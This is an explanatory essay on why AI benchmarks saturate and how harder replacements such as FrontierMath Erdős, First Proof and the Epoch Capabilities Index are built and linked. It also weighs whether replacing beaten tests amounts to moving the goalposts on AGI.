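Tier 4 lasted 14 months, and Epoch AI and OpenAI both now call it saturated. In OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8%, and Astra's lead over it is about 1.7 standard errors, too small to be reliable. Claude Opus 5, at 73.2%, is clearly behind, so the test can still distinguish some strong models from the best one. But Astra has only one problem left to solve, so the test can't measure how much the next model improves on it.

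### Tests made of unsolved problems

Epoch AI has since turned to problems that no mathematician has solved. Because nobody knows the answers, nobody can leak or mistype them. A solution would also be useful in itself, but grading one is difficult.

One approach is to choose problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy for a program to check, such as a table of numbers with a required property. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems lists 50 of these as of July 2026, each with its own checking program. Epoch AI dropped two others that month because their programs could not identify correct solutions reliably enough. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that 10 to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. Unsolved problems can therefore create a noise ceiling too, and its exact level is unknown.

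Adamczewski and Bloom instead require a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Their benchmark has 68 conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were open in August 2026, looking for problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model may prove or disprove a conjecture, so one that turns out to be false still works as a test. The model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours.

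Lean removes the need for an answer key, but someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. AI produced 18 of the 68 translations, and Bloom reviewed them. Models also have to write their proofs in Lean, which can take far more work than finding the argument. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, its written proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because it had to include a proof of a known result that Lean's library lacked. A low score may therefore reflect the difficulty of formalising a proof as much as a lack of mathematical ability.

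Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, in the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) and four other models solved none. The benchmark left models plenty of room to improve but could hardly rank them, because four tied at zero and Astra's lead was only about 1.4 standard errors. Astra did solve its two problems consistently, one in all six attempts and the other in all four. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000.

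By October 29, less than two months after the launch, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Most of the work took place outside the benchmark's rules, so it doesn't mean that models now score 25%. But the published proofs can enter the training data of later models, so Epoch AI plans to compare those models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended. If all 17 were excluded, 51 would remain, and each further solution would shrink the test again.

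### Who can write and check the questions?

As tests get harder, fewer people can write them or spot their mistakes. Crowdworkers could write GLUE-style questions in minutes, whereas a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem took a specialist weeks. Epoch AI says its main cost for the open problems is paying mathematicians. The evidence of a shortage of qualified people is indirect, but the errors in Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath suggest that careful checking had already fallen behind question writing.

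Written proofs take even more expert time, because people have to read each one. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems whose solutions are not yet public, brought thirty expert reviewers to Carnegie Mellon University for two days in October. They graded the work of five AI systems on ten problems. Referees can judge qualities that a computer check does not cover, such as whether a proof is readable and credits earlier work. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. But the organisers need new referee reports for every new system, and they may soon also need harder problems, since each of the ten was solved by at least one system.

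Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that a new reasoning test can no longer combine four properties. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarizes them as being text-only, quick to attempt, easy to grade, and a task at which human experts beat AI. FrontierMath Erdős keeps automatic grading but allows three days per problem and uses questions that human experts have not solved either. First Proof uses problems that its contributors have already solved, but it needs thirty referees for each round.

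## Is replacing a beaten test ordinary measurement or moving the goalposts?

The case for replacing saturated benchmarks rests on four premises:

1. A benchmark can compare models only if their scores can differ by more than the noise.
2. On many older benchmarks, the leading models score too close to the top for that.
3. A harder test of the same ability brings their scores back to a range where they can differ.
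4. Building the harder test takes nothing back from what a model achieved on the old one.

Replacing a beaten test is much like what an optician does when a patient reads every line of the eye chart. The optician brings out smaller letters while still accepting that the patient read the larger ones.

The item response model implies that a test must leave room for scores to differ. Researchers have to check each benchmark to see whether the leading models have run out of room, because faulty questions can also cause a plateau. In that case, the remedy is to correct the questions. Replacements also often don't test the same ability. MMLU-Pro, for example, was harder than MMLU but also contained more calculation.

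A new test doesn't change the old score, but people can still change their minds about what that score showed. The charge of moving the goalposts is about whether someone may withdraw a conclusion that they had said a pass would justify. The four premises support building a harder test, but they don't settle that question.

### How England linked its new exams to the old ones

From 2017, England replaced its GCSEs, the exams pupils take at about 16, with more demanding versions graded from 9 down to 1 instead of from A* to G. The government wanted a higher standard for a pass and a new scale to reflect it, according to *Consultation on setting the grade standards of new GCSEs in England* (2014) by Ofqual, the exam regulator. The new scale also separates the strongest pupils better, because three grades (7, 8 and 9) replace A and A*, as Ofqual's *Nine years of GCSE grades 9 to 1* (2025) explains.

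Ofqual linked the new number grades to the old letter grades at fixed points. Under the plan in its *Grading the New GCSEs in 2017* (2014), broadly the same proportion of pupils would get a 7 or above as had got an A or above, and a 4 or above as had got a C or above.

This link assumes that the pupils of 2017 were about as able as earlier ones, so it could not reveal an improvement between the last old exams and the first new ones. To detect later changes, a sample of pupils takes the National Reference Test every year. Its results influenced grades for the first time in 2026. Schools Week's *GCSE results day 2026* (2026) reports that Ofqual saw a sustained improvement in maths since 2017 and told exam boards to lower the boundaries for the upper grades.

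Matching proportions would not work for AI, because if the top fifth of models always got the same grade, the grades would hide the progress researchers want to measure. A closer equivalent of the reference test would be an old benchmark that developers still run on every new model, but they often stop running old benchmarks, and new ones usually come with their own scale. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, covers eight older question-answering benchmarks whose latest results come from models of mid-2024 or earlier. In its full table of models and benchmarks, only 6% of the cells contain a score.

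### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

Epoch AI links benchmarks after the fact. Its Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from 41 of them on one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula is the item response model with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

The slope describes how sharply a benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the fitting procedure estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using only the scores and not release dates or computing power.

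Models tested on more than one benchmark provide the link. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 90% on the old benchmark and 20% on the new one. By the formula, the new benchmark is 3.6 units harder. An older model that scored 70% on the old benchmark should get about 6% on the new one, even if nobody has tested it there. A newer model that scores 80% on the new benchmark should get about 99% on the old one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many such overlaps, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

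The overlap has to come from models that score well away from 0% and 100%. In the example, measuring a score of 50% as 51% would shift the link by 0.04 units, but measuring 98% as 99% would shift it by 0.7. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 10% and 90%. To get a good link, researchers should launch the harder benchmark before the old one is saturated.

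The index assumes that one main dimension of ability explains how models score, which is a reasonable approximation for AI models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and the median is still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single component captures about half the variance in scores. A much smaller second component mostly separates Claude models from the rest, because they were good at working through long computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

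It is less clear why one number works so well. There may be a single underlying ability, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. But if the second explanation is right, the link between these abilities depends on how companies choose to train their models, and would weaken if companies began to specialise.

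The assumption fails when people are included in the comparison. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, whereas many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four abilities instead of one and predicts unseen scores much better. But the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and four of the ten runs still placed the human groups differently. Linking is therefore more dependable between models than between models and people, although the goalpost dispute is mostly about people.

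The formula also assumes that a good enough model could score 100%. When faulty questions keep the highest possible score below that, the benchmark looks harder than it is. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet.

### Are benchmarks better at ranking than at measuring?

The index is safer for ranking models by capability than for measuring the gaps between them. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, because modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals on both scales.

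Moritz Hardt, who helped develop the theory of dynamic benchmarks, thinks benchmarks in general support rankings better than absolute scores. His evidence, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, comes mainly from image recognition. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on many other datasets. Researchers then built ImageNot, a messy collection from the web that resembled ImageNet only in size, and retrained the main models of the period on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order, but accuracy figures did not carry over even between similar datasets.

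If Hardt is right, a benchmark that can't rank the leading models has lost its main use, which is a good reason to replace it. But his view also gives less reason to treat any particular score as a pass. A model that scores 90% on one test might score 70% on another with similar content, so neither a high score on the old test nor a low score on the new one is much evidence by itself of how capable the model is. The FrontierMath audit fits this view, since correcting the problems raised every model's score but left the ranking similar.

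Hardt is less confident in rankings of language models, because a weaker model may win if it trained on material closer to the test. He suggests training all the models on the same task-specific data before comparing them, so that they are equally prepared. Another problem is that on benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a weak model can change the order of the best ones.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

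AI researchers have long complained that people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it, a pattern they call the AI effect. Chess is the standard example. Deni Ellis Béchard writes in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* that chess was treated as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then suddenly mattered less. He also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argues that people dismiss an ability as merely mechanical once a machine acquires it.

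The Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, had been the main benchmark for machine intelligence since 1950. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it decisively in 2025, and the result got little news coverage. A friend of Béchard's suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or even superhuman in intelligence.

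Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a similar complaint in 2023 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he helped to coin. He said some people now wanted a bar so high that most humans would fail it, and he took this as a sign of how much progress AI had made. Marcus quotes the remark in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* to dispute it.

Adversarial selection strengthens the charge of moving the goalposts, because it makes models score low on every new test at first. A model that gets 90% on the old test and 8% on the new one has not become worse, but anyone who sees only the latest result may think AI has made little progress.

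The strongest form of the charge is that no machine could ever meet such a standard. If people discount every test a machine passes and choose the next one from the tasks it still fails, they will always conclude that it isn't intelligent, whatever it can do. This can happen even if each replacement is reasonable on its own.

Standards have moved down as well as up. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, accuses Legg of lowering the bar by defining AGI as doing better than a typical human on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Marcus says that a definition the two had discussed earlier, without controversy, also required reliability at least comparable to human intelligence. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that common definitions of AGI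 dropped physical tasks after it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

Written, dated criteria help sort out such disputes. About 18 months before Legg's remark, Marcus had offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive, and ordinary people could not meet two of his five criteria. Legg was therefore right that some people set the bar for AGI higher than most humans could reach, but Marcus had set his there before the excitement over language models began.

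### When is it fair to say that the old test was a bad one?

People accused of moving the goalposts often reply that the beaten test was a poor measure of the ability it was meant to test. This reply is fair when they can show the flaw without citing who passed. An expert can see that an answer in MMLU's key is wrong without knowing any model's score. Anyone who read how GLUE worked could see that models had far more practice at its tasks than the people who set the human baseline. But if someone argues that a task can't have required understanding because a computer did it, the computer's success is their only evidence that the test was flawed.

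A pass can still prompt people to look for a defect in the test. They should then fix it and test again. Nadgir and colleagues did this with CORE-Bench and found that the defects did not explain the high scores.

Mitchell argues that a machine with a good score on an exam for humans can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could do. Researchers can test this objection, even though it might look like special pleading because it applies only to machines. They can compare models and people with the same exam score on the practical work that the exam is supposed to predict. If the models do as well as the people, the objection fails.

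In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 proposes a broader standard, borrowed from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Astronomers who explained Uranus's odd orbit by proposing an unseen planet predicted where to look, and the discovery of Neptune confirmed the prediction. Those who added extra circles to save the Earth-centred model only fitted it to what they already knew. By this standard, when an AI passes a test, a critic who responds with a new theory and a new test is doing science, unlike one who only finds reasons to dismiss the result.

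The essay's favourable example is the ARC-AGI series, whose designer, François Chollet, began in 2019 by defining intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Each new version has targeted further abilities, such as exploration and planning in the interactive ARC-AGI-3 of March 2026. Early scores on that version were below 1%, too low to compare models well. Lakatos's distinction also doesn't address the strongest form of the charge of moving the goalposts, because a series of tests can keep producing new knowledge without anyone saying what score, on which version, would be enough.

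### Is a harder test a better one?

AI benchmarks can become harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as hidden formatting requirements in a programming task. Printing an exam in faint ink would similarly lower everyone's marks without revealing more about what they know. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on construct validity, describes how the case for a new algorithm now largely depends on its beating earlier ones on a benchmark. If the benchmark doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to, making it harder doesn't strengthen that case.

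Google DeepMind took another approach in November 2026 with *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models answer simple questions correctly every time. It contains 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Under the strictest scoring rule, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on all four attempts. Marcus had demanded this sort of reliability in 2023, when he compared AGI to a calculator, which people expect to be right every time.

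The five best models got 96 to 98% of questions right on a single attempt but averaged only 85.8% under the strict rule. Much of the drop comes from the rule itself, which requires 16 correct answers to get credit for a family. If mistakes happened at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get credit for only about 61% of families. The models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster in particular families. This suggests specific weaknesses more than a general tendency to make mistakes, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

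The strict rule also restores some of the test's ability to tell models apart, without harder questions. The top five models are about 2 points apart on single attempts, or roughly two standard errors. Under the strict rule, they range from 80.5% to 92.4%, a gap of about three standard errors on 136 families.

Humanity's First Exam also has validity problems. Its designers kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure would look absurd. A company therefore can't use the results to estimate how often a model will fail at ordinary simple tasks.

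### How to tell the two practices apart

Four questions help to distinguish ordinary measurement from goalpost-moving. The table applies them to MMLU-Pro and to the way people treated chess after 1997.

| Question | MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Chess after Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone say beforehand what a pass would mean? | Partly: Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at 89.8% | Only loosely: chess stood in for thinking |
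| Does the old result still count? | Yes, as evidence of broad exam knowledge | As chess skill, but no longer as thinking |
| Is the reason for the change independent of the result? | Yes: prompt wording moved scores by more than the gap between two leading models | No, for anyone who changed their mind only because a computer had won |
| Do old and new scores share a scale? | Partly: some models took both tests, but the mix of subjects changed | No: no replacement test came with the change |

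A replacement test is less useful as measurement if nothing links it to the old one, but the missing link doesn't amount to moving the goalposts. Someone moves the goalposts when they drop a criterion they stated earlier and have no independent reason for dropping it, so the charge applies to people rather than tests. A person who argued before 1997 that a computer could win at chess by searching through moves, without any wider intelligence, did not need to change position when Deep Blue won.

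Humanity's Last Exam is easier to judge because Phan and colleagues said in advance that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but wouldn't prove that a model can do research. Applying that limit to Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% therefore doesn't move the goalposts. Someone who denies that the score shows expert-level performance on closed-ended questions needs a separate reason, such as the errors in the answer key.

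AGI has no such agreed terms, even where money depends on it. Scientific American reports that, under an agreement Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition includes no test or pass mark, so the panel may have to choose both after seeing what the system can do.
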